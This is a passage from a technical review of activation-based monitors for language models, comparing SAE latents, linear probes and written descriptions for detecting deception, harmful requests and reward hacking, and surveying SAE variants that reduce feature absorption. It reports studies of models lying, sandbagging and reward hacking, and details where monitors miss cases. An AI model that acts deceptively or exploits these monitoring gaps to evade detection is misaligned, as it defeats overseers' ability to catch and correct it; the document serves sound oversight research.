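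Published results rule out only some of the possibilities on this list. The same-kind probes rule out the claim that activations contain nothing that distinguishes lies from honest answers, at least for most of the kinds tested. They don't establish a shared representation of deception, because a probe trained within one test set can rely on any difference between the lies and honest answers in that set. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that probes can detect deception the model doesn't verbalise, including in cases where the transcript alone isn't enough to tell whether the model was deceptive. This makes it less likely that all such probes depend only on the text.

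Latents and raw activations scored nearly the same on Gemma 2 27B, so a gap in the dictionary is unlikely to be a general explanation. This conclusion doesn't extend to the SAE in the Secret Agenda test, which had an eighth as many latents and was for a smaller model.

A wrong label is the most natural explanation for why some of the latents in that test did not fire. A latent for misinformation in the news has no obvious reason to fire when a player conceals a role in a game. This explanation fits the latent labeled "falsehoods in political speech" less well, since the players were giving false speeches about their party.

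The results in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) hint at splitting but don't establish it. The study used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. It identified 112 units in Qwen3-4B that could switch the model between revealing and hiding a secret word, and the ten most common each appeared in 55% to 95% of prompts. The units may stand for many different concepts, such as negation and privacy, rather than parts of one concept. None of these studies tested for absorption.

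### Whether a harm monitor reads the request or the refusal

Harmful requests are easier to label than deception, because labellers can read the request. But it is hard to know what a monitor is detecting. It might be alarming words, the model's internal representation of the request as harmful, or signs that the model is about to refuse. A monitor that detects upcoming refusals is of little use as a safeguard, because it would miss the harmful requests that the model is about to answer.

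Mishra and colleagues separated these using 15 models that disagree about what to refuse. Take the prompts that only one of models A and B refuses. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which A's monitor predicts A's refusals on those prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B. Their statistic is

$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If both monitors rank the prompts identically, any ranking that raises one monitor's value lowers the other's. The two values might be 0.7 and 0.3, for example, which gives a Π of 0. If each monitor follows its own model's decision, both values are high and Π is positive. For comparison, the probability that a model's first word begins a refusal gives a Π of about 0.45.

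Mishra and colleagues applied this to 38 ways of reading activations, none of which used SAE latents. One was Latent Guard, a published monitor that compares activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. Its Π was 0.04 on the last token of the request, so it mostly tracked the request there. Π rose to 0.23 just before the reply, so by then the monitor had begun to track the model's decision.

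On reworded prompts, the models themselves refused 32% of harmful requests. At the same number of false alarms, Latent Guard caught 44% when it read the last token before the reply, but only 23% when it read the end of the request, which is the more independent reading. These figures are medians over all the models. Within a single model, the last-token version typically caught 7 points more than refusal did. In every model, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs ranked the prompts better than the version that read the end of the request. Linear probes trained on more data did about as well as classifiers given only the text.

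The researchers identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, and part of the 44% is also an artefact of this method. Of 135 audited replies to harmful requests that the method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the rest were partial answers or refusals worded differently.

An operator with SAEs for several models could apply the same test to each model's "harmful request" latent, calculating Π before relying on it. A value near 0 would not prove that the latent tracks the model's judgement, because a latent for alarming vocabulary would score 0 too. The operator would also have to show that the latent detects more than a text classifier does.

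Zhang and colleagues tested one of the deception probes described earlier on transcripts of Gemini acting as an agent, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read those transcripts. The probe's high AUROC therefore reflects what GLM represents about a visible record, not access to Gemini's intentions. That may be enough to catch a false report.

### Fiction, role-play, secrecy and alarming words

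Text about deception is far more common than deception by the model, so a latent that fires on both would mostly raise false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier findings that deception probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play, which suggests the probes partly distinguish factual from invented text.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined role-play with 8,916 replies from three models. The models answered factual questions either as a normal assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Because the character's instructions would give the answer away, the researchers also placed the true and the false replies under the same instructions. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested then failed to separate them.

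Three further test sets showed what the probes were following:

- In the likelihood test, worked examples reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- In the belief test, a character privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- In the compliance test, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it.

Every earlier probe failed on at least one of these sets, but a new probe, trained on simple facts that included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed on all three. An operator could run a candidate latent on the same sets to rule out one that fires whenever the model breaks a formatting rule, which would be useless for detecting lies.

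Whether each of these firings is a correct detection or a false alarm depends on how the operator defines deception. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's false claims as lies even when it is playing a flat-earther, because the claims contradict what the model says as a normal assistant and can mislead a user just as badly. Under Smith and colleagues' definition, a model playing a character the user asked for deceives nobody.

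Secrecy overlaps with deception even more closely. Lim, Leow and Chia defined deception as withholding information on instruction, and the two most influential units they found were labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information". They had started their search from words such as "private" and "hidden", which made such units likely to turn up. Turning down the ten most common units made the model reveal the secret word in every case where it had hidden it. But withholding information can be legitimate, as when an assistant protects a password, so an alarm on those units, or on the secrecy latent from the Secret Agenda test, could go off whenever a business told its assistant to keep something confidential.

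Alarming words in harmless requests cause similar errors in harm monitors. Mishra and colleagues include a request for synonyms of "happy" that the writer can "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered it, but Latent Guard flagged it at the end of the request. Gemma 3 12B wrongly refused it, and Latent Guard reproduced that mistake by flagging it just before the reply.

Training on such cases can move the false alarms elsewhere. One probe was trained on 2,000 examples of each class, and its threshold was set on harmless but alarming requests. It caught far more harmful prompts than the models' refusals did, but it also flagged 59% of harmless questions written in the style of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards), while the models refused 4%. A deception latent's false positive rate could mislead in the same way if it were measured only on fiction, so an operator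 should measure it separately for fiction, requested role-play and legitimate secrecy.

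## Choosing what to read: one latent, a group or a probe

An operator can build an alarm on one latent, on a group of latents, or on a linear probe that uses the raw activations instead of the SAE's latents. The probe does better in most published comparisons. But training a probe requires labelled examples, and it may learn some accidental difference between those examples. Latents are still useful, especially when nobody yet knows what to look for.

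### What splitting and absorption do to each option

As in the earlier comparison of lies with honest answers, a linear probe's score is, apart from a constant, the sum of the latents' shares and the share of the part $\mathbf{e}$ that the SAE fails to rebuild:

$$\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{e}$$

An alarm on one latent uses a single $f_i$ from this sum. A group uses a few of them, with weights that a classifier learns from labelled cases. The raw probe uses every term, including small contributions from latents that don't seem relevant from their labels.

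Splitting and absorption change which latents carry a concept, but they don't change the activation itself. They therefore leave gaps only in alarms based on latents and can't affect a probe on the raw activation.

Some studies read a latent's score before the ReLU or threshold sets low values to zero. This gives the operator a graded number and in effect turns the latent's encoder row into a linear probe. This score can recover cases that only just missed the threshold, but not fully absorbed ones. In the absorption proof described earlier, the parent's encoder row is $\mathbf{f}_1 - \mathbf{f}_2$, so a token with both features scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a token with neither.

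### Comparisons on harmful requests and other tasks

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for a practical task that SAEs would do better than simpler tools. They chose detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected a classifier using only a few latents to generalise better to unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

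The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, and some of the harmless ones contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent rewrites that were not in the training set.

A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single latent separated even the training prompts well. A group of about 20 latents did, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar set. The original SAEs weren't trained on real chat replies, and fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap to the probe. The probe did best in this test, but even an AUROC of 0.999 doesn't show that it would work well as an always-on alarm.

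A single task could simply be a bad match for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. As a practitioner would, they trained several kinds of classifier on each dataset, picked the best one on validation data, and scored only that one on the test data. When they added SAE classifiers to the candidates, one scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly.

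They then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive cases from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half the labels. Latents gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. The results with few examples matter most for tripwires, because people usually turn to an SAE because they have too few labelled cases.

These classifiers read only the last token of each prompt, and SAE classifiers beat the alternatives on just 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues instead took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, the share rose to 19.6%. That looked like a real advantage until they gave the raw activations the same opportunity, with an attention probe that learns which tokens to weigh most:

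$$\sum_t \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{q}}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{x}_s\cdot\mathbf{q}}}\,(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{v})$$

The vector $\mathbf{q}$ weights each token and $\mathbf{v}$ scores it. With this probe in the comparison, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. Much of the latents' apparent benefit had come from using the whole prompt.

A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* objects that the study used the same layer for every task. A concept might need only a few latents at one layer and many at another, so fixing the layer would hurt a small group of latents much more than a raw probe. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the non-SAE methods did best there, which gives the objection some force.

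Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found weaker support for the raw probe. They studied answerability, which is whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. Using 2,000 reading-comprehension examples, they searched an SAE with about 131,000 latents for those that best detected it. On further examples of the same kind, the best latents were correct about 80% of the time and a linear probe about 90%.

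Both the probe and the latents became unreliable on other kinds of question. For example, the probe did badly on questions about celebrities' ages, where a few latents did well, while the latents did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. The probe's scores on unfamiliar data also changed a lot when the researchers retrained it on different samples, even though the directions it learned were very similar.

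Groups of up to five latents improved accuracy on the original task but did no better than the best single latent on unfamiliar ones. When Heindrich and colleagues searched with each dataset's own labels, they found at least one latent with above 80% accuracy on that dataset, so the dictionary contained useful latents that the search on reading comprehension had missed. A deception group built from one kind of lie is likely to leave out latents that would help detect other kinds.

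Their main results use scores from before the threshold is applied, so an alarm that triggers only when a latent fires could do worse. Fewer latents were useful when read after the threshold, though some still transferred well.

### How much of the shortfall is lost information

None of these studies measured absorption. A comparison with one more classifier can at least separate its effects from those of lost information. Let $S_{\text{raw}}$ be the score of a probe on the raw activations, $S_{\text{rec}}$ the score of a probe on the SAE's reconstructions, and $S_k$ the score of a classifier on *k* latents. Then

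$$S_{\text{raw}} - S_k = (S_{\text{raw}} - S_{\text{rec}}) + (S_{\text{rec}} - S_k)$$

The first bracket measures the information lost in the SAE's reconstruction. Absorption adds nothing to this loss in the two-latent proof, because the reconstruction is perfect at every level of absorption. The second bracket measures the loss from reading only a few latents, including the effects of splitting, absorption and a poor choice of latents.

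The DeepMind team measured the first bracket for harmful intent. With the original SAE, the reconstruction probe scored 0.0018 lower than the raw probe on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. If those gaps are in AUROC, like the team's other scores, the reconstruction probe reached about 0.95 on the unfamiliar prompts. The reconstructions kept enough information to classify prompts like those in the training set but lost some of what a probe needs for unfamiliar ones.

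Fine-tuning on chat data reduced the loss on unfamiliar prompts by about a fifth, to 0.039. But it closed around half the gap for latent-based classifiers, so most of its benefit probably came from latents that matched harmful intent better, rather than from recovered information.

The second bracket is harder to explain. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may learn the right concepts badly, its dictionary may lack some of them, or its latents may represent accidental patterns just as well as they represent the real signal. They suspect a mixture of these causes, only some of which would be faults in the SAE.

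Kantamneni and colleagues report an example that looks like splitting, from a task to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase. To check whether irrelevant latents in the group caused the drop, they had a language model rank the latents by relevance and dropped the less relevant ones. This raised the AUROC by only 0.024. The main problem was that a relevant latent covered only some of the languages. Other latents may cover the rest, but the study didn't establish that.

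Their results for different SAEs don't settle whether splitting and absorption make classifiers worse. Classifiers did better with a higher L0, where absorption is rarer, but SAEs with a higher L0 also reconstruct activations better. Width made little difference, although splitting and absorption both tend to increase with width. Better reconstruction in the wider SAEs may have offset any harm.

The interpretability researcher Samuel Marks argues that such tests reveal little about SAEs. He says that even a perfect dictionary might not give sparse classifiers an advantage, because the tests measure whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that a large gap between latents and probes is still evidence against SAEs. Nanda's point is more relevant to someone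 choosing an alarm, because harmful requests that a group of latents misses and a probe catches are a drawback whatever the reason for the gap.

The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority after these and other disappointing results. By December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues were describing a wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress directly (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

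### Where latents have done better

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the best result for latents on a real-world task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so this is a vendor's account of its own work. The Japanese company Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agent. Goodfire ran the messages through a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B and trained classifiers to label each token using that model's activations. For privacy reasons, all the training examples were synthetic.

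On real messages, the SAE classifier had higher recall than every classifier on raw activations, including an attention probe. Its F1 was 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data. Rakuten deployed the SAE classifier.

A small language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE classifier when the test required the exact boundaries of each item, and beat it when finding half of the item was enough. Raw activations also did better than latents on English-only data in a test on the training distribution. The evidence therefore favours latents over probes in a mixed English and Japanese setting, but not over every alternative.

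Goodfire suggests that its SAE may have had less feature splitting because it was fairly narrow. It had 32,768 latents, eight times the number of activation dimensions, while most earlier studies used a ratio of about 32. No experiment isolated this factor, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that width had little effect between about 16,000 and 1 million latents. Other differences could also explain the result, such as the shift from synthetic to real messages, the Japanese text, and the need to label individual tokens.

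The Rakuten classifier was also a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it took all the latents as input. Its success is therefore weak evidence that an alarm on one latent would work. Personal data may also be easier to detect than lies, which can take almost any form, because a phone number looks much the same whoever writes it.

Latents weren't necessary for accuracy in Mallagundla and Patel's topic-monitoring study, which trained small networks to assign one of seven topics, such as healthcare or customer service, to each token that Gemma 3 wrote. On the 4B model, networks that read the raw activations of ten layers scored between 94.9% and 97.5% on macro-F1, the average F1 across the topics. Networks that read 150 latents per layer, chosen by the better of two simple selection rules, scored between 95.0% and 96.4%.

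The latent-based networks had 1.4 million to 3.6 million parameters, compared with 7.6 million to 20.7 million for the others. Computing the selected latents takes another 3.8 million parameters, so the total reduction is about 25% to 70%, depending on the network. Each input to the latent-based networks also corresponds to a latent that someone can inspect.

Labels help in choosing a group of latents, as the two selection rules show. One rule picked the latents with the largest total activation, without using the topic labels. The other picked those whose average activation differed most between topics. For one network on the 4B model, switching from the first rule to the second raised macro-F1 from 87.4% to 96.4%. On text that Gemma wrote, the share of tokens to which the network assigned a requested topic rose from 69% to 95%.

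### Probes that learn the wrong cue

A probe can lose its advantage because it depends on its training data. When the DeepMind team first compared harmful and harmless prompts, one of the best latents at telling them apart seemed to detect question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe trained on those prompts could have scored well by flagging anything that wasn't a question.

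The team removed this difference and others before running the final comparison, so the SAE helped produce the probe's excellent result, though it may not have been essential. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI text, where the AI text more often ended in a full stop. They found it using a latent, but also by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and looking at where its score was highest.

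Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to remove misleading cues from the probe itself. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

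The researchers then described the activations with 100 principal components, which are directions at right angles that together capture as much of the variation in the training data as possible. To choose which components a probe would use, they added one at a time, each time picking the one that most improved performance on labelled examples of the target deception. They still fitted the probe's weights only to the role-play data.

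Small sets of about 8 to 15 components raised the AUROC to 0.929 for insider trading and 0.832 for sandbagging. These scores are an upper bound, because the selection used labels that an operator facing a new kind of deception wouldn't have. They still show that the role-play examples contained a usable signal that the ordinary probe didn't isolate.

To choose components without target labels, Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to compare the examples with the highest and lowest values on each component and judge whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. A probe on the 19 components it rated highest reached 0.881 for insider trading, closing 78% of the gap to the upper bound, but only 0.662 for sandbagging, closing 25%. The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily tended not to transfer.

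This is a promising way to use interpretation without an SAE. Principal components don't depend on which latents fire, so absorption can't leave gaps in them. However, the results come from one model and one source of training examples, and the researchers didn't ablate the chosen components to check whether the model uses them.

Reward hacking is easier for operators to target than deception because it is common during training. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs when it tested three large open models on three benchmarks for AI agents. Goodfire's definition is broad and includes copying a memorised solution instead of solving the problem. At a base rate of 50%, an alarm with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have 94% precision, compared with under 1% in the earlier example, where bad sessions were rare.

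Goodfire's probe needed only simple synthetic examples of code. Its direction is the difference between two averages:

$$\mathbf{v} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{x}\mid\text{hacking}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{x}\mid\text{not hacking})$$

To check what the direction represented, the researchers looked for internet text that activated it strongly. They found passages about computers designed to do well on speed tests and about an AI system that cheated by hiding information in an image. The training examples contained code, so the match with ordinary prose about cheating makes it less likely that the direction tracks only a superficial cue. Goodfire says the probes also catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss.

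*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) further reduces the need for real examples. Qu prepared a monitor on an early version of a coding model, without any model-written examples of reward hacking. The monitor uses a small number of variables to summarise how the activations change over the course of an answer. When later training made hacking more common, the unchanged monitor still detected it. This is encouraging for operators who can't collect bad cases in advance, though coding tasks offer clearer evidence of cheating than most conversations do.

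Monitors for reward hacking can also use latents. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains SAEs, then fits linear classifiers that score each token as a model writes.

### Reading activations as text

Natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words, let an investigator start without a list of concepts. They have no fixed dictionary, so the splitting and absorption found in SAEs don't arise in the same form. Their descriptions can still leave out a concept that is present or include one that isn't.

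Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these descriptions when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. On a separate benchmark, AI agents had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than those using other methods, and sometimes succeeded without access to the data that had made the model misaligned. This is strong evidence that the descriptions help with discovery, where an investigator can check whether a lead is false.

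The method is less well suited to an alarm that runs continuously. A language model has to write a passage for every activation, and something else has to decide whether that passage indicates deception. Either step can miss a case. A linear probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the activation, and it produces a score, which makes setting a threshold much easier.

Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained language models to write example texts that strongly activate a given direction. An example is easier to check than a description, because researchers can run it through the original model and see whether it activates the direction. Feng's method produced working examples for 89% of SAE latents held out from training.

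An operator could use this to find out what a probe has learned, or to collect examples for a latent so rare that a search of 2 million tokens would find almost none. Like a latent's top passages, these examples can show that a probe or latent responds to the wrong cue, but they can't establish its recall.

### Which option suits which job

The choice depends mainly on whether the operator can already describe and label the event.

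| What to read | Labels needed to build it | Best use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | None, if its description seems to fit | A lead to investigate | It misses whole kinds of case |
| A group of latents | Examples of every kind of case | An alarm whose inputs people need to inspect | A new kind of case uses latents outside the group |
| A probe on raw activations | Positive examples and similar harmless ones | A standing alarm | It learns an accidental cue |
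| Written descriptions | None | Investigating a suspicious episode | A description omits or invents something |

All four need labelled cases for testing. By the earlier arithmetic, testing for a false positive rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless cases, and testing for a recall of 95% takes 59 bad cases, all of which must be caught.

For a standing alarm, a reasonable order of work is:

1. **Look for leads.** If nobody can yet define the event, read latents and written descriptions on suspicious transcripts. Individual neurons are another option. Shone and Dunlap chose them from their descriptions and the text that activated them, without labels or an SAE. Confirm each lead by changing the prompt or ablating the unit.
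2. **Collect labelled cases.** Include several kinds of bad case and harmless ones that resemble them. Keep at least one kind of bad case entirely out of training.
3. **Train a probe on the raw activations.** For long text, include a version that can weigh tokens differently. A handful of positive examples may be enough to start, as the spam experiments described earlier suggest.
4. **Find out what the probe detects.** Read the text on which it scores highest, and list the latents that differ most between the two classes. If they point to punctuation, format or topic, fix the training data and train again.
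5. **Build a group of latents from the same labels.** Compare it with the probe at the same false positive rate on the kind of case that neither saw in training. Use the group if it catches more, or if the ability to inspect it is worth the extra misses.

One latent is enough only if it performs as well as the probe on every kind of case. It may do so for a narrow, concrete target, but the comparisons on harmful intent and answerability don't suggest that it will for a broad one.

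Sometimes step 2 is impossible because no available data separates the unwanted behaviour from something similar. Marks gives the example of a model that reports what it thinks a person believes, rather than what it believes itself. If the two beliefs match in every labelled case, a probe cannot learn the difference. Someone who understands the latents might still be able to keep the relevant ones and exclude the rest. Marks sees this as one of the main reasons to pursue interpretability, but another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would often arise if people put as much effort into creating better data.

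## Training dictionaries that split and absorb less

Latents would be more useful for monitoring if SAE training didn't favor latents that fail to fire on some of the inputs they should detect. Several research groups have tried to fix this by changing the training loss or the structure of the dictionary. Their changes greatly reduce absorption on the standard first-letter tests, but each has a drawback.

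### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries nested inside one another like Russian dolls. Their largest SAE for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all of them. The main part of the loss adds up the errors:

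$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes.

In an ordinary SAE, the latent for words starting with S can stay off on "short" because the latent for "short" also supplies the starts-with-S direction. But if the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later, the smallest dictionary can't use the "short" latent, so turning off the S latent would leave a reconstruction error.

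We can estimate the size of the effect from the two-latent absorption proof. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent, and each level has an L1 penalty of weight λ. When both features are present, absorption of degree δ reduces the penalties by 2λδ but adds δ² to the inner dictionary's error. Within that family of weights, the loss is smallest at δ = λ. With λ = 0.1, the parent latent would fire at 0.9 when the child feature is present, whereas an ordinary SAE would push it to zero.

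Bussmann and colleagues saw absorption in SAEs trained on a small model of children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on words such as "she" and "girl" and on female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, its counterpart stopped firing on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a separate latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female names still fired on her name.

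On Gemma, at an L0 of 40, the absorption score was 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number on each token. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

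However, the nesting protects a general latent only from latents in later levels. More than half of the latents in the largest SAE are in the last level, where nothing stops one from absorbing another. Representing first letters early reduces the error a lot because they are so common. But a latent for the model's own deception would reduce the average error very little, so it might well end up in the last level with latents for particular kinds of lie, which could absorb it.

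### Why narrow dictionaries blur concepts

The early levels of a Matryoshka SAE have a different problem because they are, in effect, narrow SAEs. *Feature Hedging* explains the problem using a parent feature and a child feature that occurs only when the parent does. Both are as common as their counterparts in the first toy model of absorption. An SAE with only one latent can't represent both features separately, so it reduces its error by mixing them.

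Suppose the latent uses one direction for both encoding and decoding, at an angle θ from the parent's direction towards the child's. If the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$ and with the child with probability $p_{11}$, the average squared error is

$$p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

This is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 2p_{11}/p_{10}$. With $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$, θ is about 13 degrees, so the latent contains about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. The SAE trained in the paper learned roughly the same mixture. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the child never occurs without the parent, so mixing them doesn't make the latent fire more often.

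When the child implies the parent, this mixing does little harm to recall, because the latent fires more strongly when both are present. Hedging does more harm when two features are merely correlated. A deception latent that had mixed in some of the "money" feature could fire weakly on an honest invoice, causing a false alarm. If two features tend not to occur together, the SAE mixes a negative amount of the second into the latent for the first, so the latent fires more weakly when both are present and can miss the first feature.

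To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If the old latents had mixed in concepts that the new ones now represented, their decoder directions should shift along the new latents' directions. They shifted more along those directions than along random ones. Hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below, but was still present at 65,536.

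In one case, the new latent fired on links to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

Narrowing a dictionary reduces absorption but makes hedging worse, so an operator can't solve the problem just by choosing a narrow one. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off between their levels. Hedging adds part of the child feature's direction to the parent latent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts part of it, so *Feature Hedging* proposes weighting each level's loss separately to make the two effects cancel.

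In an artificial test with three equally common child features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave nearly perfect latents. But when the children were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, no single weight worked for all three. At the best compromise, the parent latent still mixed in some of the most common child and partly switched off when the rarest was present. This is a problem for a tripwire, which may need to catch the rare cases.

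The researchers gave each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one when training on Gemma. The resulting SAEs beat both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmark measures and kept absorption low.

### Tying specific latents to general ones

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary. A latent can have a parent in an earlier level, and it can fire only when that parent fires:

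$$f^*_{\text{child}} = \begin{cases} f_{\text{child}} & \text{if } f^*_{\text{parent}} > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The loss sums the reconstruction errors from each level, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Every few thousand steps, training also moves dead latents to parents that fire often or that fire on inputs the SAE reconstructs badly.

This rule prevents a child from completely absorbing its own parent, since the child would turn off too. But a latent in another branch can still absorb the parent, and the parent can still fire weakly, perhaps below an alarm's threshold. When the parent misses a case, every latent below it is off as well, so adding those latents to the alarm wouldn't recover the case.

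Cao and colleagues found that a latent that fires only when another does may be unrelated to it in meaning. In one of their SAEs, a latent for expressions of time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", had an apparent child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent also fired weakly on those words. They therefore also require both latents' decoder directions to align with a probe for the child's concept. An operator who looks for absorbers by conditional firing could use the same check.

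Cao and colleagues compared SAEs with about 24,600 latents on GPT-2 Small. They found that Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs had similar levels of splitting and absorption, both lower than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. Their main drawback is that they have more dead latents, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid tree structure.

### Concepts with more than one parent

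Each latent in a tree has only one parent, but financial fraud involves both deception and money. If the tree places a fraud latent under money, that latent can fire while the general deception latent is off.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, argue that single-parent trees are too restrictive for this reason. In their dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for appellants in lawsuits had three parents: one for the language of appeals, one for words such as "appeal" and "appellant", and one for the parties to a case. All three parents were active on 91% of the tokens where the child fired. The child fired on 99% of the tokens where all three parents were active, but on at most 38% of the tokens where any given parent was active.

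About 24% of the latents that had a parent had more than one, so trees, which allow each latent only one parent, leave out some real relations. However, the method found neither parents nor children for 65% of all active latents, so only about 5% of the total had several parents.

The AG-SAE design selects a complete set of parents for each latent, then moves the part of the latent's decoder direction that belongs to the parents back to them. In the absorption proof, the child latent carries an amount δ of the parent's direction, and the parent latent fires at 1 − δ. Moving that amount back restores the parent latent's activation to 1 without changing the reconstruction.

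Shen and colleagues also applied this step once to an SAE they had already trained. Absorption fell from 42% to 28%, with almost no change in reconstruction, so the method might be able to repair a published dictionary. But it accepts a set of parents only if they fire on enough of the child's tokens. A parent that fires on none of them can't qualify, which may be one reason two thirds of the absorption remained.

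### Penalising overlap across a batch

An L1 penalty adds up activations one token at a time. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add a penalty that looks at each latent's activations across a whole batch of tokens. For each latent *i*, it finds the latent *j* with the most similar decoder direction. If $Z_i$ is the list of latent *i*'s activations in the batch and ρ is the cosine between the two directions (or zero if the cosine is negative), the penalty is the average over all latents of

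$$\rho^2\left(\|Z_i\| + \|Z_j\|\right)$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares.

For example, suppose that in a batch of 100 tokens the parent feature is present on 25 tokens and the child on five of those, both at strength 1. Without absorption, the activations add up to 30. With full absorption, the parent latent fires on 20 tokens and the child latent fires at $\sqrt{2}$ on five, for a total of 27.1, so the L1 penalty encourages absorption. Penalising the batch norms discourages it, because they add up to $\sqrt{25}+\sqrt{5}=7.24$ without absorption and $\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{10}=7.63$ with it.

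The norms alone would still allow partial absorption. In this example, the sum of the norms is smallest, at 7.07, when the parent latent fires at two thirds of its strength on the child's cases. The factor ρ² removes that incentive because it falls to zero when the two directions are at right angles. But the factor also pushes apart latents for different concepts whose true directions are similar, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this needs further study.

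The penalty may do little for very rare concepts. Jin and colleagues used batches of 2,048 activations, so a concept present on one token in a million would appear in about one batch in 490. They also applied the penalty only at every fifth step. They found no sign that absorption was worse for rare letters, but even words that begin with Q are common compared with the events that many tripwires have to detect.

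### Comparing the reported gains

The table shows three comparisons on Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction is the share of variance explained, except in Jin and colleagues' study, where it is a score that reaches 1 if the model's predictions don't change.

| Study | SAE | Absorption | Latents per letter | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues, L0 of 40 | BatchTopK | 0.49 | 3 | 72% |
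| | Matryoshka | 0.05 | 1 | 70% |
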